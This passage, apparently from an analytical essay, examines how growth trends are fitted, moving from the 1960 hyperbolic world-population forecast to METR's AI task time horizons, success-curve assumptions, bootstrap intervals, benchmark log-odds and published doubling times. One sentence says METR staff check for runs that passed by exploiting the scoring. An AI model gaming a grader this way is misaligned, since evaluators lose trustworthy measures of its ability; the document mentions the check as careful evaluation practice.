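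The date at which the curve reaches infinity was harder to establish than the curvature. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted this date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years. Each of these errors is between a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the date became more certain mainly because it was getting closer. These figures assume that growth was hyperbolic.

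Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated that the singularity would come in 2052, plus or minus 10 years, a range that doesn't overlap with the original one. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports exponents between 0.7 and 1 for later datasets. In an interactive version of the curve in the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, an exponent of 1.17 and a date around 2100 match the data reasonably well by eye. A later date can partly offset a higher exponent, just as a higher ceiling can offset a lower growth rate in a logistic fit.

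Fitting population with a curve that reaches infinity was also a choice. In *Footprints to singularity*, Bystroff and Ustaoglu (2021) fitted population from the second millennium up to 1970 with a curve whose growth rate rises exponentially, which makes it superexponential but finite at every date. Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that few people who use a hyperbola expect the infinity to happen. A hyperbola can still describe growth well for a period, though probably a shorter one than an exponential can.

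### When population left the curve

The table compares the 1960 hyperbola with United Nations estimates of mid-year world population, in billions.

| Year | 1960 hyperbola | UN estimate | Population relative to curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 12% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11% above |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% above |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 12% below |
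| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 38% below |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 72% below |

The forecast was good for three decades and, if anything, too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to falter around 1993. According to Willms, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date when the equation predicts infinite population. UN figures show population falling below the curve at about that time.

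But the acceleration had ended long before. Johansen and Sornette date the peak of the population growth rate to 1970, when population was growing by about 2.1% a year and the curve by 1.8%. By 1980 population was growing by about 1.8% and the curve by 2.1%. Population stayed above the curve for more than another decade only because it had built up a lead. Anyone comparing totals would have noticed the change some twenty years late.

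This helps explain why accounts disagree about when the hyperbolic formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says the divergence was evident from the late 1970s, which fits the growth rates but not the totals. *End of the world in 2026?* says it began around 2000. *Hominid evolution* (2010) found no clearly observable deviation from the formula, but with a later date than von Foerster's for population becoming infinite. A later date absorbs some of the slowdown, so a refitted hyperbola can appear to fit for years after growth has stopped accelerating.

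The choice of plot can also hide the change. If the exponent is 1, the reciprocal 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when N would become infinite. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) recommends plotting 1/N because a hyperbola on ordinary axes seems to have separate slow and fast phases, which tempts readers to look for a take-off that never happened. The plot is useful for studying the distant past but a poor choice for recent data, because it squeezes large values together near zero. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* finds a straight line from 1700 to 2000 that reaches zero in 2030. A hyperbola with that date should have been growing by 3.3% a year in 2000, but population was growing by only about 1.3%.

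Critics had known from the start that the curve must fail. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes a *Science* news report on their objection that population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The objection is correct, but the curve's doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until mid-2025, half a century after actual growth slowed. One critic, the public health expert Harold Dorn, predicted that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, but he was wrong. According to Cohen, growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed limiting families to slightly over two children, but their equation couldn't be used to predict whether or when that would happen.

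## How task time horizons are measured and scaled

AI ability has no obvious unit, unlike the world population data behind the 1960 hyperbola, which counted people. Each point on METR's chart is an estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took to complete them and what curve an analyst fitted to the results. Changing any of these can alter the shape of the trend.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's co-authors. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and METR stresses that it isn't the time an AI model can work unaided. AI models are typically several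 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From task attempts to one point

METR's 228 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to make timed attempts with the same instructions as the AI models. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is an average on a log scale. For times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task usually has about four attempts, but METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

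METR then runs each AI model on every task, usually six to eight times, and a scoring program marks each run as a pass or fail. Staff look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and check that the model had a large enough computing budget.

Adding tasks improves a time horizon estimate more than adding runs of the same tasks, because an AI model tends to get the same result on a task every time. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

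The next step is to fit a success curve. METR assumes that an AI model's chance of success, p, falls as the human time t rises:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

For each AI model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When the task length t equals h, the probability of success p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

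Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour and 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Each doubling of the time a task takes humans cuts the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by about a third. The table shows the resulting curve.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
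| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

This logistic curve relates success rate to task length, not calendar time. It levels off at 100% because no success rate can be higher, which has no bearing on whether time horizons will level off over the years. An analyst uses release dates only after calculating h for each AI model, plotting each h against the model's release date and fitting a growth curve to the points.

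METR builds the confidence interval by resampling. It draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each sample. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks and attempts.

### How much the analysis matters

In March 2026 Alexander Barry published a research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, just after METR had corrected a mistake in its software. The software had been applying regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, which made every success curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% time horizons of the strongest AI models and tended to lower those of the weakest, so growth looked a little faster than it was. The correction cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

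The curve's steepness, β, matters so much because METR has few tasks on which the newest AI models usually fail. Suppose an AI model succeeds at 60% of six-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is 11.8 hours if β is 0.6, but 9.2 hours if β is 0.95. The same increase in β raises its 80% time horizon from 1.2 hours to 2.1.

Barry produced almost exactly this shift by changing every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the whole fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

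Barry tried several other success curves. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional lapses, and another gave all AI models the same steepness. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% time horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Barry compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the other families. The curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best, which suggests there are too few tasks to estimate a separate steepness for each model.

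The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained models on them. Leaving these out usually moves the 50% time horizon by 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it cut the figure to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning optimisation tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded at one of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the drop shows only how far a few tasks can move a result. If so, it could happen again with any model that is unusually good at one kind of long task.

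Human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they seem, because tasks whose times are overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the time horizons of the best AI models. To estimate by how much, Barry added noise to the human times, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This rough method suggests that the leading models' time horizons should be reduced by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

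The table shows the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon | Doublings below METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 11 h 59 min | 0 |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | 0.4 |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 0.7 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 0.7 |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1.2 |

All of these lie within the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra cites, though the lowest is only just inside it. However, they are all on the same side of METR's estimate, and the corrections mostly affect the newest AI models. The noise correction, for instance, makes little difference to the 50% time horizon of any AI model before Claude Opus 4.5. Errors like these affect the shape of the growth curve. If the last three points of the worked series were 0.7 doublings too high, the fitted curvature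 would rise by about one standard error.

METR's human times leave out failed attempts, which biases time horizons in the opposite direction, because people who give up or fail might have needed longer to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for those failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found time horizons 28 to 47% higher. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the time horizons by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, their times would understate how long a typical professional needs for the longest tasks, and growth would be faster than it looks.

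### Where the tasks run out

The first set of tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed much longer ones to keep up with AI progress. In January, METR (2026) moved to the present set, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. None takes more than 30 hours. Cotra counts 19 tasks with estimated times above eight hours and reports that, by February, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

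On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The formula for the success curve shows why. With a β of 0.6, an AI model with a 16-hour time horizon should succeed at 60% of eight-hour tasks and 41% of 30-hour tasks. One with a 64-hour time horizon, two doublings higher, should succeed at 78% and 61%. The two AI models therefore differ by only about 20 percentage points even on the longest tasks in the set. If each of the 31 long tasks counts as one independent trial, the standard error of a success rate is about 9 points, so an AI model at either level could easily get results typical of one with a time horizon twice or half as long.

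More runs on the same tasks would hardly help, because repeated runs so often give the same result. METR needed longer tasks, and it added some in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that recent AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, which is well beyond the old limit.

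Timing several people on a task that takes a week is expensive, and expert estimates of task length are noisier than measured times. Adding longer tasks also changes the quantity METR estimates. When METR changed its task set in January, it attributed the resulting shifts in time horizons mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. An analyst who joins measurements from different sets into one series could therefore mistake the effect of new tasks for a change in the growth rate, unless METR has measured enough AI models on both sets.

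Measured time horizons depend heavily on the kind of tasks in the set. The progress up to a working week comes mainly from tasks whose answers a program can check. In one open-ended task, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

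### A percentage has to level off

Even when measurements are perfectly accurate, the scale can change the shape of the growth curve. For example, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores rose by about 93 points in 18 months but can rise only 4.2 more, so their growth must now slow almost to nothing, however quickly AI models improve.

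Log-odds remove this limit. The odds are the score divided by what is missing from 100%, so 3% is odds of 0.03 and 95.8% is odds of 23. This is the ratio x/(K − x) used earlier for logistic curves with a known ceiling, with K equal to 100%. The odds on ARC-AGI-2 doubled 9.5 times in the 18 months. Two scores can't show what happened in between, but suppose that the log-odds rose steadily and continued to do so for another three months:

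| Months after May 2025 | Score | Gain over three months, in points | Log-odds, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | | −5.0 |
| 3 | 8.5% | 5.5 | −3.4 |
| 6 | 21.8% | 13.3 | −1.8 |
| 9 | 45.6% | 23.8 | −0.3 |
| 12 | 71.6% | 26.0 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 88.4% | 16.7 | 2.9 |
| 18 | 95.8% | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 21 | 98.6% | 2.8 | 6.1 |

Progress speeds up for a year and then slows sharply when measured in percentage points, but it is steady in log-odds. On an ordinary log scale, growth in the score itself slows from the start. The score has already doubled five times and has less than a tenth of a doubling left.

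Using log-odds also assumes that the step from 3% to 8.5% represents the same gain in ability as the step from 88.4% to 95.8%, which can't be confirmed from the scores. Log-odds also magnify errors near the top. One percentage point equals 0.06 doublings of the odds at a score of 50%, but 0.4 at 95.8%. If a few faulty questions limited the best possible score to 97%, the last log-odds figure would be 6.3 instead of 4.5, and progress that looked steady would have accelerated. So log-odds work best in the middle of a benchmark's range, and a short series that runs from one end to the other is weak evidence about curvature.

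### What the ECI measures

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines its benchmarks through an equation that uses log-odds in much the same way:

log-odds of score = α(C − D)

Here C is the ability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker AI models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of scores. As AI models reach the top of one benchmark, the index relies on harder ones, so it can continue to rise.

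The ECI measures a general tendency to score well on benchmarks. On any given benchmark, a one-point gain means the same increase in log-odds wherever on the scale it occurs. This assumes that every benchmark's scores follow a logistic curve, and that the curves differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, ECI scores could still rank AI models fairly well, but the distances between them would be largely arbitrary. Claims about acceleration are especially affected because they depend on those distances.

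A high score on the ECI also doesn't guarantee good work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other AI models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### A tenfold increase is not always equally hard

The time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work, which is meant to avoid the arbitrary units of the ECI. However, METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve whose slope could vary, using the same curve for every AI model.

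They found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Their version predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AI models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

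A flat stretch like this can create a burst of growth on its own. Suppose ability rises steadily, fast enough to double the time horizon three times a year outside the flat stretch, but each doubling between 2 and 30 minutes requires only a quarter of the usual gain in ability. The time horizon then crosses that range in about 4 months instead of 16. Its growth rises from three doublings a year to twelve, then returns to three, and a series that ended during the fast stretch would look superexponential. The factor of four is invented, but the same effect can occur wherever extra length adds little difficulty.

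METR's published chart partly avoids this effect. METR's method draws a straight line through the flat stretch, so the resulting time horizons are closer to Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores than to their corrected time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring ability without intending to. If they are right, the chart is better evidence of steady growth in ability than of steady growth in task length, even though its vertical axis is in units of time.

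No one knows the shape of the relation beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could flatten again or become unusually steep for longer tasks, and that an analyst who checks only a straight-line fit would not notice. The same caution applies to the week-long tasks that METR added in November.

### Does ability have a natural unit?

Critics of these scales can also object more generally that a test can show that one AI model is better than another, but not how much better without a further assumption. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which, has the same problem. Diamond is at 10 and corundum at 9, but the scale doesn't show whether that gap in hardness is larger than the one between 9 and 8. Any rescaling that keeps the AI models in the same order fits the ranking equally well, and some rescalings turn a straight line into a curve that accelerates or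 levels off. On this view, the question of whether AI ability is growing exponentially has no answer until someone chooses a unit, and no unit is the natural choice.

The apparent size of an advance in time horizon depends on whether it is measured in hours or doublings. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months. Measured in hours, that gain is larger than all earlier AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, it is 1.3, compared with 6.2 from GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5. Both calculations are correct, but few people would accept the one in hours as a description of how much ability improved.

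METR argues for measuring tasks by human time in a blog post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which shares its title with the original paper. The time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it. A plausible reason is that AI models often seem to have the knowledge and skill for each single step but struggle to string many steps together, and longer tasks usually have more steps. Hours of work also mean something outside the test, unlike points on an index. An employer who wants to know when AI models can do week-long tasks needs a measure in hours, whether or not equal ratios of hours represent equal gains in ability.

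This answer works well for software tasks but less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a task takes humans was only weakly related to AI success in understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same on a broad range of work tasks. Even within software, METR found that AI models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. The time horizon is best read as the length of well-specified, checkable tasks that an AI model can manage, which is narrower than general ability but has a clear meaning.

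The meaning of a time horizon becomes less clear as tasks get longer. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because separate people could solve them. Cotra argues that much human work at the scale of months can be divided in a similar way. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project splits fairly naturally into parts, and projects that take years nearly always do. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need.

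In the extreme case, an AI model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could also complete projects of any length by dividing them up. Its time horizon would become infinite after only a modest gain in ability. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But even if dividing up projects worked only partly, it would still make time horizons accelerate. An analyst who had only the time horizon measurements could not distinguish this effect from faster progress in the AI models themselves.

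## Error bars on doubling times

To estimate how fast AI models' time horizons are growing, METR fits a least-squares line (the line with the smallest total squared residuals) to the logarithms of the time horizons and calculates the doubling time from the slope, as Moss describes in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. An interval around that doubling time can look very narrow, so it matters which uncertainties the interval covers.

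### From a slope to an interval

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the quantity and u the time from the middle of the window. The slope of the least-squares line is b = Σuy/Σu², in doublings per year. If each y has independent scatter s, the standard error of b is s/√(Σu²). For n evenly spaced points over S years, Σu² is about nS²/12, which gives

standard error of b ≈ s × √(12/n)/S

In the worked series this is 0.5 × √0.8/2.5, or 0.18 doublings a year. For a 95% confidence interval, the analyst multiplies by 2.16 instead of the usual 1.96, because with only 15 points the size of the scatter is also uncertain. The slope is therefore 3 ± 0.39, or 2.61 to 3.39 doublings a year. Dividing 12 months by each figure gives a doubling time of 4 months, with an interval from 3.5 to 4.6 months. The interval extends further above 4 than below it because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope.

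A badly measured point has only a modest effect on the slope. Suppose the last AI model in the worked series had the same uncertainty as Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon of 12 hours has an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Moving that point to the bottom of its interval would lengthen the doubling time from 4.0 months to 4.2, and moving it to the top would shorten it to 3.6.

### Why a narrow interval can hide a tripling

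The curvature test showed that the same 15 points are consistent with a rise from 1.6 to 4.4 doublings a year. The doubling time would then fall from 7.5 months at the start to 2.7 months at the end, and both values are outside the interval of 3.5 to 4.6 months.

The interval is for the average pace over the window, so there is no contradiction. Steady upward curvature lifts both ends of the series above the straight line by the same amount, so the best-fitting line doesn't tilt. Its slope is still 3 doublings a year, the correct average of a pace that rose from 1.6 to 4.4.

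Forecasters usually want the pace at the end of the data. In a log-quadratic fit this is b + cS, where b is the pace at the middle of the window and c is the curvature. With evenly spaced points, the errors in b and c are independent, and S times the standard error of c is √15 times the standard error of b. The standard error of the final pace is therefore √(1 + 15) = 4 times that of b, which is also the average pace. For a worked series that showed no curvature, the interval for the current doubling time would run from 2.6 to 8.3 months.

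An analyst who reports a current doubling time of 3.5 to 4.6 months has assumed that the pace didn't change, and most of the estimate's precision comes from that assumption.

### What METR resamples

METR's resampling method is called a hierarchical bootstrap, and Barry's research note for METR (2026) describes the steps. For one AI model, METR draws 79 task families at random from the 79 in the set, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and about 29 are left out. It resamples tasks and attempts in the same way, and recalculates the weights before each refit. The middle 95% of the resulting time horizons form the confidence interval.

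The levels are necessary because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If it succeeded half the time on those tasks, the results of any two attempts at one task had a correlation of two-thirds. Six attempts at one task would then provide only about as much information as 1.4 attempts at different tasks. A bootstrap that resampled all attempts together would treat the six as independent, and its intervals would be far too narrow.

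The bootstrap captures much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Barry considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. But the bootstrap can only resample tasks that METR already has, so if the longest takes 30 hours, no resample will include a 40-hour task. It also keeps every task's human time fixed, however few people attempted the task.

Resampling tasks also keeps the list of AI models fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that developers could easily have released a somewhat stronger or weaker set over the same period. The standard error calculated from the residuals does cover that possibility. To include it in a bootstrap, an analyst has to resample the AI models as well.

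### Errors that neighbouring points share

METR resamples the tasks separately for each AI model, although all the AI models attempt the same tasks. This doesn't affect the interval on a single time horizon. But an analyst who combines these separate draws to get an interval for the trend wrongly treats the AI models' errors as independent.

The time horizons of AI models with similar ability depend on the same few tasks, because a time horizon is most sensitive to tasks that the AI model solves only sometimes. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's original data, the range that the leading AI models of 2025 had reached. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its time horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, which came mostly from cybersecurity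 contests. Any later AI model with better cybersecurity skills would have gained from those same tasks.

Suppose the time horizons of the last five AI models in the worked series all depend on tasks that are too easy for their recorded length, which raises each horizon by half a doubling. The slope then rises from 3 to 3.25 doublings a year, about one and a half standard errors. The residuals show little sign of the error because all five points shift together. More generally, if each point's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next one's, and the correlation fades for points further apart, the standard error of the slope rises by half. The interval for the doubling time should then be 3.4 to 5.0 months instead of 3.5 to 4.6. Intervals that ignore the correlation would contain the true average doubling time only about four times in five.

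Resampling can deal with much of this if the analyst gives every AI model the same draw of tasks, refits all the time horizons and fits the trend line before drawing again. An unusually easy set of tasks will then raise the time horizons of neighbouring AI models together, as it does in reality. A long series is also less exposed than a short one. A commenter on the critique pointed out that the six-year trend doesn't rest on those few tasks, since earlier AI models depended on much shorter ones.

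### Which AI models count as the frontier

METR's bootstrap starts from a chosen list of AI models, usually only those that set a record. In the worked series, eleven or twelve of the 15 AI models would set a record on average. These would lie about 0.16 doublings above the true trend, because an AI model is more likely to set a record when its error is positive. The excess is nearly constant across the series, so it raises the fitted line but barely changes its slope.

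A rule for choosing which models to test is more of a problem if it changes partway through. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that bear on the risks of AI acting autonomously, so it warns that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable AI models. When it last updated the chart's list of measurements in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models without a time horizon. If evaluators test nearly everything in the early years and only the most promising releases later, the late points will be too high and the trend too steep. But the missing models could equally have raised the trend.

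### The choice of start date

A longer window gives a smaller standard error. If developers release AI models at a constant rate, halving the window also halves the number of points, and the standard error rises 2.8-fold. However, a long window includes older growth that may no longer be relevant, so an analyst has to choose between a precise estimate of an average that may be out of date and a rough estimate of the recent pace.

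ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave three doubling times for METR's original tasks: about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In doublings per year these are 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7. The post appeared in August, so the figure for 2025 covered less than eight months. With five evenly spaced AI models over eight months and a scatter of half a doubling, the standard error would be about 0.95 doublings a year. The gap between 1.7 and 2.7 is hardly larger than that, so the 2025 figure taken alone was weak evidence of faster growth.

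A steady series can also appear to speed up. If an analyst fits one line to the first seven AI models in the worked series and another to the last seven, the later slope will be steeper by at least one doubling a year about 9% of the time, even though the true pace is constant. For example, the doubling time could appear to fall from 4.8 months to 3.4. An analyst who tries several start dates and reports the most striking result will find such a change even more often. The usual confidence interval assumes that the analyst chose the window before seeing the data, so it is too narrow if the data influenced that choice.

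### METR's published doubling times

METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen by almost half in twenty months. Time Horizon 1.1 in the table is the set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. The last estimate comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Published | Tasks | Release dates of AI models | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original set | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 1.7 |
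| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | Longer tasks added | Up to 2026 | About 3.6 months | 3.3 |

The sources of the change are easier to separate in doublings per year, because rates, unlike doubling times, can be added. The total rise is about 1.6 doublings a year, and moving the start date from 2019 to 2023 accounts for 0.9 of it. That step adds no new AI models or tasks, since METR's two January estimates use the same task set and end date.

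Between March 2025 and January 2026, with the start date still in 2019, the pace rose by only about 0.15 doublings a year, a tenth of the total. This rise reflects both the AI models released during the rest of 2025 and the change of tasks. The remaining third, about 0.5 doublings a year, came with the November 2026 update, which included newer AI models and longer tasks. The table can't show how much of either step came from the tasks alone.

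The part of the fall that comes from the later start date may reflect a real change. If growth did speed up after 2023, the later start gives a better estimate of the current pace, and the 2019 line is misleading. But the fall from 7 months to 3.6 does not show that growth doubled in speed between March 2025 and November 2026. The drop from 4.3 months to 3.6 is also less dramatic than it looks, because both figures lie inside the interval for the worked series. Determining whether the pace changed in 2026 requires evidence beyond these two numbers.

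Estimates for even shorter windows vary more. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, puts the doubling time at about 4 months for AI models from 2024 and 2025 and about 3 months for those from 2025 alone. It calls METR's earlier suggestion of a recent doubling time of 3 to 5 months fairly speculative because the estimate rested on six data points.

Researchers sometimes treat the spread between windows as the uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic analysis of whether AI research could accelerate itself, takes a doubling time of four to seven months from METR's work. This is more cautious than using one window's interval, but METR's next estimate, published less than four weeks later, was below the range. The widest range still contains every estimate in the table. It comes from METR's announcement of its original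 result in March 2025, in which Kwa and colleagues wrote that they were fairly confident of a trend of around 1 to 4 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 3 to 12 months. That range reflected their judgement about everything that could be wrong with the method.

### Why an error in level leaves the slope alone

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in METR's human times through to the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is less than the sampling error in the worked series. The time horizons changed much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, or 0.4 to 0.6 doublings. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction.

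Logarithms explain the difference. If every human time is wrong by the same factor k, every time horizon h becomes kh, and

log₂(kh) = log₂ k + log₂ h

If an error multiplies every time horizon by the same factor k, all the points on the chart move up or down by log₂ k and the line keeps its slope. An error that isn't quite constant changes the slope only slightly. If counting failed attempts raised the first time horizon in the worked series by 28% and the last by 47%, with a steady change in between, the slope would increase by 0.08 doublings a year, or less than 3%.

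An error in level still affects forecasts, but it moves every date by the same amount. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if METR's time horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the arrival of a given ability would shift by only about two years. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at 7 months each, or one year at 3.6 months each. The choice of start date had a larger effect than a tenfold measurement error, since fitting the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone brought their forecast for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years.

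### The error that would not cancel

An error that grows with task length changes the slope. Suppose a task's recorded time is k × (true time)^g. On a log scale, k affects only the level, but g multiplies the slope. If g is 0.9, the measured growth rate is 90% of the true one.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error of this kind, because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, but tasks recorded as 16 hours would take a typical professional 32 hours, and the error grows evenly on a log scale in between. The recorded range then covers 9.9 doublings and the true range 10.9, so true growth is 10% faster than measured. A published doubling time of 3.6 months would become 3.3 months.

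The correction is small for such a large error only because the error builds up over the whole range. If the recorded times are accurate up to 4 hours and the entire error appears between 4 and 16 hours, METR records two doublings across that stretch when there were really three. The doubling time there would be 2.4 months instead of 3.6. A fit to recent AI models alone would include most of that error, while a fit that starts in 2019 would dilute it.

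How human task times are defined can affect the estimated doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems with estimated human times, and found a doubling time of under 3 months. They suspect this differs from their original result partly because the benchmark's creators excluded the time a programmer needs to become familiar with the code. METR's times include much of this learning because its contractors start with little background on a task.

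As an invented example, if becoming familiar with the code takes 15 minutes, leaving that time out shortens a 20-minute task to 5 minutes but a 4-hour task only to 3 hours 45 minutes. The gap between the two tasks grows from 3.6 doublings to 5.5, so the same progress over the same months would appear about 50% faster.

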